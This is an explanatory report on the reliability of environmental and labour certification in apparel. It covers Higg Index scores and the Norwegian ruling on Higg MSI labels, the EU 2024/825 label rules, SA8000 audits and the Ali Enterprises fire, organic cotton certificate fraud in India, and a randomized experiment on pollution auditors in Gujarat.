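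Cascale found that a small number of large factories produce a disproportionate share of emissions, so the typical factory can make a substantial cut while the total barely falls. For example, if nine factories that emit 100 tonnes each cut their emissions by 22 percent, and a tenth that emits 9,100 tonnes changes nothing, the group's total falls by only 2 percent.

Growth in production can also cancel out progress. texfash's *Apparel, Footwear and Textiles Industry Remains Off Track on Energy Decarbonisation* notes that emissions rose in 2023 because higher production outweighed small gains in efficiency. Emissions rose another 6.3 percent in 2024, according to the Apparel Impact Institute's *Taking Stock of Progress Against the Roadmap to Net Zero 2026* (2026). These industry totals include factories that do not use the FEM, and emissions might have risen even faster without it, but widespread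 use of the FEM has not been enough to reduce the industry's emissions.

### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have tested whether factories with higher Higg scores later perform better on independent measurements or are more likely to pass a certifier's inspection. There therefore seems to be no direct comparison between self-assessment and certification for the Higg Index, and the evidence on certificates comes from other factories and farms.

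Researchers could run a fairly simple test of whether the scores predict performance by comparing factories' self-assessed and verified scores from 2023 with later meter readings, laboratory tests of wastewater, and inspection results. They would need to include factories that had stopped reporting and account for each factory's starting point, since a factory that was clean in 2023 will probably still be clean in 2026 whether or not it has improved. If the self-assessed scores predicted later results almost as well as the verified ones, buyers would have less reason to pay for verification.

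It would be harder to test whether the FEM causes improvement. The module is "nearly ubiquitous" in the clothing and footwear industry, according to O'Rourke, so few similar factories remain as a comparison group. Many small workshops don't use it, but they differ from large exporters in too many other ways.

Researchers could more easily test the incentives that O'Rourke and Lollo thought were missing. A brand could choose by lottery which suppliers receive longer contracts in return for improvements, then compare their measured energy use with that of its other suppliers. If a brand instead gave more orders to every factory above a certain score, researchers could compare factories just above the cut-off with those just below it, which should be similar in most other respects. Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, applied this method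 to more than 1,000 factories supplying the clothing retailer Gap, to estimate the effects of labour ratings with and without a threat of penalties. A cut-off for Higg scores would have to use verified answers, because factories could otherwise overrate themselves just enough to pass it.

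## Higg scores on product labels and the consumer regulators

Factories share their FEM scores mainly with buyers, but in 2021 the coalition began encouraging brands to show Higg data to shoppers. That data came from the Materials Sustainability Index (MSI), a tool that helps designers choose fabrics. A year later, Norway's consumer regulator concluded that one brand had misled its customers with MSI figures.

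### How the MSI scores a material

The MSI covers a material's production from the farm or oil well until the fabric is ready for sewing. According to KPMG's *Technical review of the Higg MSI and Higg PM tools* (2023), the MSI measures five kinds of impact: global warming, nutrient pollution in water, water scarcity, fossil fuel use, and chemistry. It estimates each impact per kilogram of material produced, using data from industry and life-cycle databases.

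Users see the results in physical units, such as kilograms of carbon dioxide, and as scores. A score compares the material's impact with the average for the industry's most-used materials, weighted by the volumes the industry used in 2016. A material with twice the impact gets twice the points, so high scores are bad, unlike in the FEM.

Product labels showed shoppers a simpler version of the Higg scores, which covered four kinds of impact and used global averages. According to the Norwegian Consumer Authority's *Guidance to the Sustainable Apparel Coalition*, brands could compare a "preferred" material, such as organic cotton, only with the conventional version of the same material, so they could not use the label to compare cotton with polyester.

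An average cannot support a claim about one garment, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose conventional cotton takes an average of 1,000 litres of water per kilogram and organic cotton takes 800. Half of the organic cotton comes from rain-fed farms that use 100 litres per kilogram, and half from irrigated farms that use 1,500. A brand sells T-shirts that each contain 200 grams of organic cotton and labels them as using 20 percent less water.

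| Cotton in the shirt | Water per kilogram (litres) | Water per shirt (litres) | Compared with average conventional cotton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, average | 1,000 | 200 | – |
| Organic, average | 800 | 160 | 20% less |
| Organic, rain-fed farm | 100 | 20 | 90% less |
| Organic, irrigated farm | 1,500 | 300 | 50% more |

The average is correct, but the label is wrong for every shirt made with cotton from a single farm. A shopper who buys a shirt made with cotton from an irrigated farm is buying one that took more water than the conventional average. A brand that buys thousands of tonnes from many farms could still use the figure to estimate its total water use, as long as its suppliers resemble the world average.

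### The labels and the Norwegian ruling

The coalition wanted all 250-plus of its members to publish sustainability ratings by 2025, The Business of Fashion reported. H&M and Amazon tried the labels. Norrøna, a Norwegian outdoor brand, used a label to market an organic cotton T-shirt as "less thirsty" than a conventional one. Friends of the Earth Norway complained to the Norwegian Consumer Authority, according to *Telling it like it is*, a critical account from Consumption Research Norway (SIFO), a research institute at Oslo Metropolitan University.

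In June 2022 the authority concluded that Norrøna's marketing was misleading and therefore illegal. It had four main objections:

- Global averages did not document a claim about a specific product, although shoppers would probably think the numbers described the shirt in front of them.
- Some of the cotton data was out of date, and the coalition had not shown that it was still valid.
- The organic cotton figures came from a 2014 study whose authors had warned against using it for a formal comparison with conventional cotton. The MSI made that comparison anyway.
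- The label left out other relevant environmental impacts, so shoppers could not judge the overall benefit.

The Norwegian Consumer Authority told Norrøna to stop using Higg data in consumer marketing by 14 August, as reported in Ecotextile News' *Higg data declared illegal on consumer labels*. It also warned H&M, although it had not investigated the company's marketing in the same way. In a letter to the coalition, *Misleading marketing of organic cotton garments using Higg MSI data* (2022), the authority said that the coalition shared responsibility for its partners' claims and could face penalties for similar breaches after 1 September. It said that using the index to market to consumers was likely to break the law, but that using it to choose materials was not.

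Meanwhile, The New York Times suggested that big brands were using the index to justify choosing plastic-based materials over natural ones. The Business of Fashion doubted this because most marketing for such materials contained no data. It also noted that the index's critics included lobby groups for wool, silk and leather.

More than half of H&M's scorecards presented clothes as better for the environment than they were, according to a Quartz investigation reported in Just Style's *H&M defends transparency amid claims of bogus environmental scores*. Mondaq's *H&M sued over sustainability claims* describes a scorecard on which H&M claimed a dress had taken 20 percent less water to make, one of several cases in which the company allegedly presented negative results as positive ones. The investigation seems to have prompted a proposed class action against H&M. The company said technical issues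 and human error had caused irregularities, which it was looking into.

Almost two weeks after the Norwegian announcement, the coalition paused the labels worldwide, according to texfash's *SAC Pauses Higg MSI, Announces Third Party Review*. Amazon removed its labels, and H&M began doing the same.

Anyone who compared H&M's scorecards with the Higg database could have spotted a reversed figure, but the same comparison would not have exposed the problem with Norrøna's label. A verifier like those who check FEM answers could have confirmed that the shirt was organic cotton and that the percentages matched the MSI, and would have had no reason to object. The problem was the method and how Norrøna used it, so finding it required something closer to an adequacy review, in which someone assesses whether the figures can support the claim.

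### What the expert reviewers found

The coalition then hired the consultancy KPMG to organise a review by ten experts, who examined the MSI and the Product Module as they stood in March 2023. Nine were independent of the coalition, and the tenth worked for Cotton Incorporated, an affiliate member. Some of the nine still had a commercial interest in the subject, as they included employees of the sports retailer Decathlon and the New Zealand Merino Company.

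The experts praised the amount of data in the MSI, its broad range of materials and its ease of use, though some qualified much of this praise. A majority, which KPMG defined as at least seven of the ten, agreed that it covered the industry's most common materials and processes. A minority thought it was enough on its own to guide design decisions within a single category of material.

Most disagreed, and wanted the coalition to build the MSI into the Product Module, which follows a product from raw material to disposal. They mainly objected to comparing materials by the kilogram. In the cotton example, suppose the organic fabric has to be 30 percent heavier to do the same job. A shirt then needs 260 grams of organic cotton, which takes 208 litres of water on average, compared with 200 litres for the conventional shirt, even though organic cotton uses less water per kilogram.

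The experts also criticised the tools for using factory averages. Two cotton T-shirts made with the same techniques, one in the best factory and one in the worst, would probably get the same score, even if the worst factory's impact was several times higher. Most therefore wanted the tools to use energy and water data from specific factories, including data from the FEM.

This matters because much of a fabric's impact can come from the mill. The Geneva Center for Business and Human Rights' *Amplifying Misinformation* cites data for cotton in which textile manufacturing contributed over eight times as much to global warming as fibre production. At that ratio, switching to a fibre whose production emits 20 percent less would cut the combined total by only about 2 percent. Water use may differ, since irrigation happens on the farm.

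Most of the experts also wanted to expand the five impact categories to the 16 in the EU's method for measuring products' environmental footprints. They recommended dropping the points score, which relied on old volume figures and could shift when the industry changed its mix of materials. They also said companies needed an outside review before sharing life-cycle results with anyone else.

The experts differed on how serious the problems were. Natascha van der Velden, an independent researcher, wrote that the tools followed neither the formal rules nor the scientific practice of life-cycle assessment, and "could lead to incorrect results and conclusions". Reinout Heijungs of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam thought the developers had generally balanced quality and feasibility well. On a few topics, the panel could neither suggest a practical improvement nor name an existing industry tool that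 did better.

The coalition replied that many of the recommendations were already in its plans and that it expected to address most of them within about a year. It defended some of its choices, such as accepting studies that supplied only final results, without the underlying inputs and outputs. About half the experts wanted it to stop accepting these studies, but the coalition answered that excluding them would shut out much of the latest data and force it to fill the gaps with worse substitutes.

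Consumption Research Norway (SIFO) reports that the coalition has repeatedly argued that imperfect data should not stop companies from using the index. But Tonje Drevland, who was responsible for the Norwegian case, said that "wrong information is worse than no information". The coalition's argument is much stronger for designers than for shoppers. Designers may otherwise have to guess, and they can look up the assumptions behind a figure, while shoppers see a few percentages on a label. However, SIFO points out that poor data may do more harm when used between businesses, because brands base more decisions on it. A designer who picks the wrong fabric can affect thousands of garments.

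The coalition and KPMG left consumer claims out of the review's scope because EU rules on such claims were still changing. The review therefore could not approve the MSI for use on labels.

### What the EU now requires of a label

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), which EU countries had to apply from 27 September 2026, bars companies from showing consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority established the label or it is based on a certification scheme. The directive defines a sustainability label as a voluntary trust mark, quality mark or equivalent that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics.

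A certification scheme must certify that the product, process or business meets certain requirements, and must make its terms public. It also has to meet four criteria:

- The scheme is open on fair terms to every company that is willing and able to comply.
- Its owner develops the requirements in consultation with experts and stakeholders.
- It has procedures for dealing with breaches, including suspending or withdrawing the label.
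- A third party monitors compliance by an objective procedure. Its competence and its independence from both the scheme's owner and the company must rest on international, EU or national standards.

The European Commission's non-binding *Questions & Answers* (2026) adds that a company may own the scheme whose label it displays, but the scheme's owner and the third party must be separate legal entities. The Commission also states that existing labels that do not meet the requirements have no transition period.

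Enforcement may be uneven at first. A directive generally binds companies only once a country has put it into national law. In *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, the European Environmental Bureau complained on 28 September that too many countries were late.

No Higg score appears to meet the definition by itself. The MSI has no pass mark, so nobody certifies that a shirt has met a requirement. FEM verification has no pass mark either, and the verifier may work for a customer. A brand that put a Higg badge on its clothes would therefore probably break the new rule, unless Cascale or someone else built a qualifying certification scheme around the badge.

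A written claim such as "the cotton in this shirt took 20 percent less water than conventional cotton" is probably not a sustainability label if it appears without a badge or similar mark, and it is too specific to fall under the directive's ban on generic environmental claims. It must still pass the older EU test for misleading marketing, which Norwegian law also follows. The authority's objection to global averages would apply to it as it did to Norrøna's label.

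A brand could not avoid this problem by making the claim vaguer, because the directive bans generic claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the brand can show recognised excellent environmental performance. It can show this through the EU Ecolabel, certain officially recognised national or regional ecolabels, or top performance under other EU laws, but not through a good Higg score.

Brands can still use Higg data to choose materials and suppliers, because the directive covers only marketing to consumers. It usually doesn't cover company sustainability reports either, but a brand that repeats a figure from its report in an advertisement has to follow the consumer rules.

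The new rule regulates who checks a label more closely than how demanding the label's standard must be. The Commission lets each scheme set its own requirements, so a scheme with weak ones could qualify if it met the other conditions. The definition also does not stop a company from choosing and paying the body that inspects it. However, regulators can still find that a certified label misleads consumers.

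## Certified factories and certified cotton

SA8000 is a labour standard for workplaces and, unlike the Higg Index, it has a pass mark. Outside firms inspect the workplaces, and an accreditor supervises those firms. SA8000 is therefore a better test of whether independent certification leads to reform.

The evidence on certified factories is not encouraging. Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, received an SA8000 certificate three weeks before a fire there killed more than 250 workers in September 2012. Large Chinese companies with certificates paid better wages than similar companies without them, but they had already done so before they were certified.

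### How a factory gets an SA8000 certificate

According to its *SA8000® Accreditation Program*, Social Accountability International (SAI) owns the SA8000 standard and decides how auditors should check it, but leaves the audits to certification firms. SAI recognises only certificates from firms accredited by Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), which it calls its "independently managed division". SAI therefore owns both the standard and the body that supervises the firms selling certification. Accreditation lasts five years, during which SAAS conducts at least two annual surveillance audits of the certifier, which include watching its auditors at work (SAI's *Apply for SA8000 Accreditation*).

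A factory seeking certification first gets an offer from a certification firm and signs a contract. Under TÜV NORD CERT's *Description of the SA8000:2014 certification procedure*, auditors evaluate the factory's management documents (Stage 1) and then carry out the main audit (Stage 2). The lead auditor makes a recommendation, and a decision maker at the firm awards or refuses the certificate.

Certified factories then have regular surveillance audits and a full reassessment every three years. Bureau Veritas' *SA8000 Certification Process* calls the surveillance audits semi-announced, which normally means the factory knows roughly when the auditors will come but not the exact day. Another certifier's page, *SA8000 Audits*, says the certifier will agree all but one of these visits in advance, with the other unannounced. Certifiers may also make special visits to investigate complaints.

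The factory is the certifier's client and typically pays for the certificate, as the OECD research found for garment certificates generally. In Type Investigations' *The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits Not People* (2020), a former factory manager in India said that getting an SA8000 certificate was "like a feather in your cap" and almost guaranteed orders. SA8000 is demanding on paper. Companies are expected to pay a living wage, not just the legal minimum, within two years of their first certification.

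SAI published a new version of SA8000 on 1 January 2026 (*What has changed in the SA8000:2026 Standard?*). According to DNV's *Revision of SA8000*, certified factories can switch to it only at a recertification audit, and audits against the new version became available in stages between June and November. Most current certificates are therefore probably still for the 2014 version.

### The fire at Ali Enterprises

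RINA, an Italian certification company, issued the factory's certificate on 20 August 2012, and the fire broke out on 11 September. RINA had left the inspection to a Pakistani firm, RI&CA. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour-rights groups, SAI said that two RI&CA auditors spent a total of 10 audit days on site over two visits. That is much longer than most Higg verifiers spend, so lack of time is unlikely to explain what the auditors missed.

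The campaign compared their report with what came to light after the fire:

| Subject | Auditors' report | Evidence after the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | One unit | Three units |
| Exits | Two on each floor | Only one emergency exit on the first and second floors |
| Fire-safety training | Had taken place | Had not taken place |
| Wooden mezzanine | Not mentioned | Many workers died on it |
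| Health and safety overall | Satisfactory | Locked fire escapes, blocked windows and a fire alarm that did not work |

Clean Clothes Campaign is not a neutral source, because it later joined a complaint against RINA. But SAI conceded part of the campaign's case, acknowledging that an evacuation training session for which RINA had supplied a certificate could not have taken place. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286* also cites an SAI report which found that the auditors had overlooked falsified documents and that the factory had denied them access to some areas. Auditors can miss a good forgery, but they know when they have been refused access, and that refusal alone was a reason to withhold the certificate.

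The auditors' report contained no photographs of the part of the factory with the mezzanine, and the campaign questions whether the auditors ever entered it. In its current form for auditors, the *Interim Minimum Audit Report* (2026), SAI asks them to list their photographs and link each one to a finding. This should make such a gap easier to spot if someone at the certification firm knows the site's layout.

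It is still unclear who or what started the fire. In 2020 an anti-terrorism court sentenced two members of a political party to death for arson, and a higher court upheld the sentences in 2023 (Dawn's *SC allows Muttahida to become party in Baldia factory fire case*). Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted both men on 10 June 2026, giving them the benefit of the doubt (Aaj News' *SC acquits two death-row convicts in Baldia Town factory fire case*).

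Even if the fire was arson, the number of deaths depended on whether workers could get out. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) commissioned Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, to simulate the fire on a computer for use in court. ECCHR concluded that a few more exits, accessible stairways and clearly marked escape routes would have saved many lives (*The KiK/Pakistan case in Germany*). The SA8000 standard covered fire safety, so its auditors were supposed to check for these features.

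### The certifier's defence

RINA (2018) maintains that the factory complied with SA8000 when it was assessed about two months before the fire. It argues that photographs taken afterwards show very different conditions. It has declined to release the audit report, citing legal reasons, so outsiders cannot compare the report with the photographs.

Certifiers often defend themselves by arguing that an audit samples conditions on particular days and cannot rule out later changes. After the fire, SAI argued more broadly that social standards and audits had improved thousands of workplaces but were "not a guarantee against poor management, accidents or corruption".

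The defence is reasonable for some of the hazards at Ali Enterprises. A supervisor can lock a fire escape or stack garments in front of an exit within minutes of the auditors leaving. But the defence does not explain why the report described one unit instead of three, or recorded training that never happened. Those errors were already in the report when RINA's technical committee approved it on 3 August.

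If the auditors last saw the factory two months before the fire, their findings were already about six weeks old when RINA issued the certificate. RINA believes that conditions deteriorated badly enough in those two months to breach the standard. If conditions can change that quickly, a three-year certificate is weak evidence of safety on most of the days it covers, and surveillance visits need to be frequent and unannounced to compensate. After the fire, SAI made unannounced safety visits obligatory, but only in Pakistan.

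Buyers had treated the certificate as assurance about current conditions at the factory. KiK, a German clothing retailer that bought from Ali Enterprises, said in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent firm had audited the factory four times, until no fire-safety problems were left. The last audit was in December 2011. KiK said it had placed its orders in good faith, and mentioned the SA8000 certificate as further reassurance.

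The record of Hansae Vietnam, a complex of 12 garment factories with nearly 8,500 workers, suggests that even frequent audits can miss serious abuses, so unlucky timing is probably not the main problem. Clean Clothes Campaign lists 26 audits there in 2015, many by large firms such as Bureau Veritas, SGS and UL. The Worker Rights Consortium, a monitoring group that takes no money from the industry, began investigating the same year after two strikes. It interviewed workers away from the factory and reported forced overtime, verbal abuse and the firing of pregnant workers. A later joint investigation also found extensive wage theft.

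If each of the 26 audits had an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a long-running abuse, the chance that all of them would miss it would be about one in 10,000. But many of the audits covered only one or two of the factories, and their reports are confidential, so some may have recorded abuses that brands then ignored. If most of the auditors did miss the abuses, they probably shared a weakness that repeating the same kind of audit would not correct, such as interviewing workers where managers could see who was talking.

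Some certifiers also argue that a hazard was outside the scope of their audit, as TÜV Rheinland did about the structure of Rana Plaza, the Bangladeshi factory building that collapsed in 2013. This can be a fair defense of the auditor's work, but it is little help to a buyer who thought someone had checked the building.

### Who was held responsible

SAI suspended new SA8000 certificates in Pakistan and had certifiers re-examine health and safety at every certified organisation during 2013. It also banned certifiers from subcontracting audits in high-risk countries. RINA lost its authority to issue SA8000 certificates in Pakistan but kept it elsewhere, according to Clean Clothes Campaign. The campaign also cites New York Times research indicating that SAI had ignored warnings about RI&CA.

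In September 2018, an association of survivors and victims' families, together with unions and campaign groups, complained about RINA to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that mediates disputes under OECD guidelines for multinational companies but cannot order anyone to pay compensation. After two mediation meetings in 2019, the complainants agreed to sign the resulting settlement, but RINA refused. The settlement would have led to payments to the families and required RINA to improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

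The Italy National Contact Point (2020) then recommended that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture" to the families without admitting liability, and take more care in high-risk countries. It could not publish the mediator's report because RINA objected. OECD Watch reports that by August 2022 RINA had given money to a school in Lahore but nothing to the families, and had not apologised. RINA said that it had not caused the fire and that it had updated its procedures for managing risk.

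The buyer, KiK, paid more than the certifier did, signing a compensation agreement in 2016 worth a little over $5 million. Four Pakistanis also sued KiK in Dortmund, but the court dismissed their claim in 2019 because they had filed it too late. Lawsuits over other disasters have also done little to establish that inspection firms are liable. In 2017 a Canadian court dismissed a class action by Bangladeshi workers against Bureau Veritas and the retailer Loblaws over Rana Plaza.

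Workers have a weak legal position because the certifier's contract is with the factory, or sometimes with a buyer. They suffer most of the harm from a bad audit but usually cannot read it. A certifier may still worry about its reputation or accreditation, but RINA's experience suggests that it may lose business in only one country even after a very serious failure.

Confidentiality can also make it harder for a standard's owner to follow up on complaints. In 2025 the campaign groups SwedWatch and AwazCDS-Pakistan reported on labour conditions in Pakistan's home-textile factories. SAI replied that it could not tell whether any of the factories had a valid SA8000 certificate because SwedWatch had withheld their names (*SAI disclosure re- use of certification scheme at factory*). SAI called that decision understandable and said it was taking steps to follow up.

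### Whether certification improves pay

One disaster cannot show how certified factories usually compare with others. In *Evaluating the Impact of SA 8000 Certification*, Hiscox, Schwartz and Toffel (2008) knew of no study that had made this comparison for SA8000, and they did not make it either. They reviewed research on other labour codes and explained what a convincing study would need.

Selection effects weakened much of the research that Hiscox and colleagues reviewed. For example, a survey of more than 1,200 coffee farmers in Peru, Nicaragua and Guatemala found that farmers with Fair Trade certification generally got higher prices and sold more coffee than uncertified farmers nearby. But their cooperatives might have been better organised before certification. Hiscox and colleagues recommended assigning certification by lottery wherever possible, and using data from before and after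 certification on both certified producers and similar uncertified ones.

Distelhorst, Stroehle and Yang (2025), in *Self-Regulation for Reputation-Sensitive Buyers*, followed this advice except that they had no lottery. They studied large companies in China in the early 2000s, using official data that tracked the same companies over time. According to a summary, *Companies That Self-Regulate Benefit In Commercial Ways Too*, they matched this data to SAI's records of 199 companies certified between 1998 and 2008.

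Companies that later got certified already paid higher wages than comparable companies that did not. After certification, they hired more people and exported more, but their domestic sales did not change significantly. The researchers found no evidence that certification raised wages further.

In this sample, the certificate was informative, despite widespread concern that companies could bribe or fool certifiers. A buyer could have used it to find better-paying suppliers, and the extra exports suggest that buyers did use it. But the certified companies seem to have paid well already, and certification doesn't seem to have made them pay better.

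However, companies may have raised wages before certification to pass the audit. The researchers say that companies "work hard to pass the bar for certification". A company might pay 1,000 yuan a month in 2001, raise this to 1,100 in 2002 to prepare for its audit, and get its certificate in 2003. If wages then stayed at 1,100, a comparison of 2002 with later years would show no gain, even though the standard caused the raise. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that certification does not lead to continued improvement than that it never leads to any.

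The study's data are also almost 20 years old. It measured pay rather than fire exits or forced overtime, so SA8000 might have improved safety without affecting wages. Audits by customers seem to have affected some conditions and not others. *Does customer auditing help Chinese workers?* (He and Perloff, 2013) found that such audits had no effect on blue-collar wages, overtime or union membership, although audited companies were more likely to provide rural migrants with medical and unemployment insurance.

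The consequences of failing seem to matter a great deal. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) studied companies in China certified to ISO management standards and found that the companies chose how closely to comply, partly based on how much their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. Two companies with the same certificate could therefore behave quite differently if only one had a customer who would stop buying when it broke the rules.

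Hiscox and colleagues describe a case in which the penalty came from the government. The US Department of Labor could block sales of clothes from sewing contractors that broke wage law. To avoid this, clothing manufacturers agreed to monitor their contractors. Surveys of randomly selected contractors in California and New York between 1998 and 2001 found that monitored ones complied with the minimum wage much more often than others, except in New York in 2001. Manufacturers may have chosen better contractors to begin with, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference. Still, these private monitors had a reason to find violations, since the government could block sales of their employer's goods if they missed one.

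### How false certificates entered organic cotton

Certifying cotton is harder in one respect than certifying a factory. An inspector can see a blocked exit, but organic and conventional cotton look the same, so certifiers have to follow the fibre through documents.

Farms first need a certificate that their cotton is organic. The Global Organic Textile Standard (GOTS) covers the later stages, from the gin, which separates fibre from seed, to the finished product. Each company that processes the cotton needs a scope certificate, which shows that it can handle organic goods under the standard. A transaction certificate then records the seller, buyer, product and weight for a particular sale.

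Before issuing a transaction certificate, the certifier checks that the company is not selling more organic material than it bought. This works well against a mill that relabels extra yarn as organic, but it fails if the documents for the raw cotton are false. Suppose a mill buys 100 tonnes of organic cotton with a genuine certificate and 50 tonnes of conventional cotton with a forged one. It loses a fifth of the fibre in spinning and sells 120 tonnes of "organic" yarn. The certifier sees 150 tonnes in, 120 tonnes out and a normal amount of waste, so the figures match. A third of the yarn is conventional, but every later buyer gets a genuine certificate for it.

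Fraudsters in India exploited this weakness. In October 2020 the organisation that runs GOTS announced that it had found forged raw cotton transaction certificates that seemed to come from the Indian government's tracking system for organic products. The forgeries had QR codes that led to a copy of the government's website, so a buyer or certifier who scanned one would have seen what looked like official confirmation. The organisation estimated that the fraud involved up to 20,000 tonnes of cotton, about a sixth of India's organic production, and it banned 11 companies from certification.

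In January 2021 the US Department of Agriculture ended an agreement under which it had accepted organic certifiers supervised by the Indian government. After an 18-month transition, Indian exporters of organic products needed certifiers that the department itself had accredited. At the end of 2021 the European Commission stopped recognising five organic certifiers in India. Both measures covered much more than cotton, and the Commission was mainly concerned about contaminated food. The measures brought certifiers under closer supervision, but did not remove the need to check each certificate with its supposed issuer.

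India revised its organic programme in January 2025 and introduced a new version of its tracking system. GOTS released Version 8.0 of its standard in 2026. texfash's *GOTS Version 8.0 Introduces Stronger Due Diligence, Governance and Chemical Controls* reports that certified companies must now carry out due diligence in line with OECD guidelines. Textile Insights' *GOTS 8.0 Strengthens Textile Supply Chain Accountability* (2026) adds that the new version requires anti-corruption policies and safeguards against conflicts of interest, and includes updated rules for residue tests.

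Due diligence would help most if it led a mill to question an unusually cheap supplier, or to look up a certificate in the official database instead of scanning the code printed on it. Laboratory tests do not depend on paperwork. Most conventional cotton in India is genetically modified, which organic rules prohibit, so testing raw cotton can catch many cases of conventional cotton being passed off as organic. But dyeing and other processing break down the DNA, so the test is much less reliable on a finished shirt.

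## An experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists used a lottery to change how some plants got their pollution auditors. Their experiment helps show how much it matters that factories usually choose and pay their certifiers, which a single case like the Ali Enterprises certificate cannot. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors under the usual arrangement often made up their readings, and that the same audit firms reported far more honestly under different terms.

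### How plants bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), farmers had gone to court because the state had not stopped factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. Each highly polluting plant had to hire an audit firm every year. The firm's staff visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

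The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Before the study began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

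### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them into a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left 240 in the old one. Among plants that filed at least one audit report, 88 percent of those in the new system and 93 percent of those in the old one were textile factories.

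The new system differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised. This covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, typically about 10 days later. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check, but nobody announced the visits.
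- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay did not change.

An auditor who reported a violation under the old system risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor. Under the new system, the plant could not replace its auditor or change the fee. It could still offer a bribe, but the repeat checks made it riskier for the auditor to accept.

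Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants in the old system. They did not tell the auditors or send the results to the regulator. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

### Readings just below the legal limit

The clearest signs of false reporting came from measurements of particles in boiler smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the old system reported 73 percent of plants between 112.5 and 150 milligrams, just within the limit, and only 7 percent above it. In the repeat measurements, 19 percent of plants were in that range and 59 percent were over the limit.

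The repeat measurements did not bunch below the limit. They would have if the auditors' readings had been honest and had bunched there because plants cleaned their smoke only as much as the law required, or because the regulator had set the limit to suit the plants.

The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who skips the measurement still has to write down a number, and a number slightly below the limit attracts little attention. The auditors' reports therefore made it hard to identify the cleanest plants as well as the dirtiest.

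Some of the gap may have arisen because auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly for the day. This could lower an honest auditor's readings, but would be unlikely to put nearly three-quarters of plants in the same narrow range. Plants in the new system also knew when their auditors were coming, so advance notice does not explain why reporting differed between the two groups.

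Auditors misreported other pollutants too. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit for eight air and water pollutants, based on the researchers' estimates for the last audit season.

| System | Repeat measurements within the limit | Auditors' readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. For boiler smoke, its auditors still reported 39 percent of plants as just within the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat measurements.

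The same audit firms reported more honestly in the new system, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked in both systems at once. Comparisons within firms found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Screening out dishonest firms would therefore have missed much of the problem, because the same firm could be fairly honest at one plant and lenient at another.

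### How much pollution fell

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had not filed reports. Plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The 95 percent confidence interval for this reduction runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

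Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimated fall in air pollution was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, gives a combined reduction of 28 percent for air and water pollutants without separating the two.

A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also affected the average. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to believe the extreme readings were real, since these plants had violated the rules before and their other samples were dirty too. Still, the evidence that auditors reported more honestly is much stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

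The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Plants that were already fairly clean changed little, and nearly all the improvement came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of plants.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in less than 10 percent of cases. When they found pollution above 10 times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent of cases. An honest report was therefore a much greater risk to a very dirty plant than to one slightly over the limit.

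### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI auditing, attributes the greater accuracy to paying auditors from a common pool, although the experiment also changed who chose the auditors and who checked their work.

The changes probably depended on each other. If the researchers had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings. If they had only added repeat checks, plants would still have chosen their auditors, so auditors would still have wanted a reputation for leniency. If they had assigned auditors randomly but kept the old fee, auditors might not have been able to afford to do the work.

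The timing of the bonus for accuracy provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution had been falling at plants in the new system during the first year, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump in the old system. The bonus therefore seems to have made auditors more honest, but this evidence is weaker than a lottery would provide, because something else could have changed at the same time.

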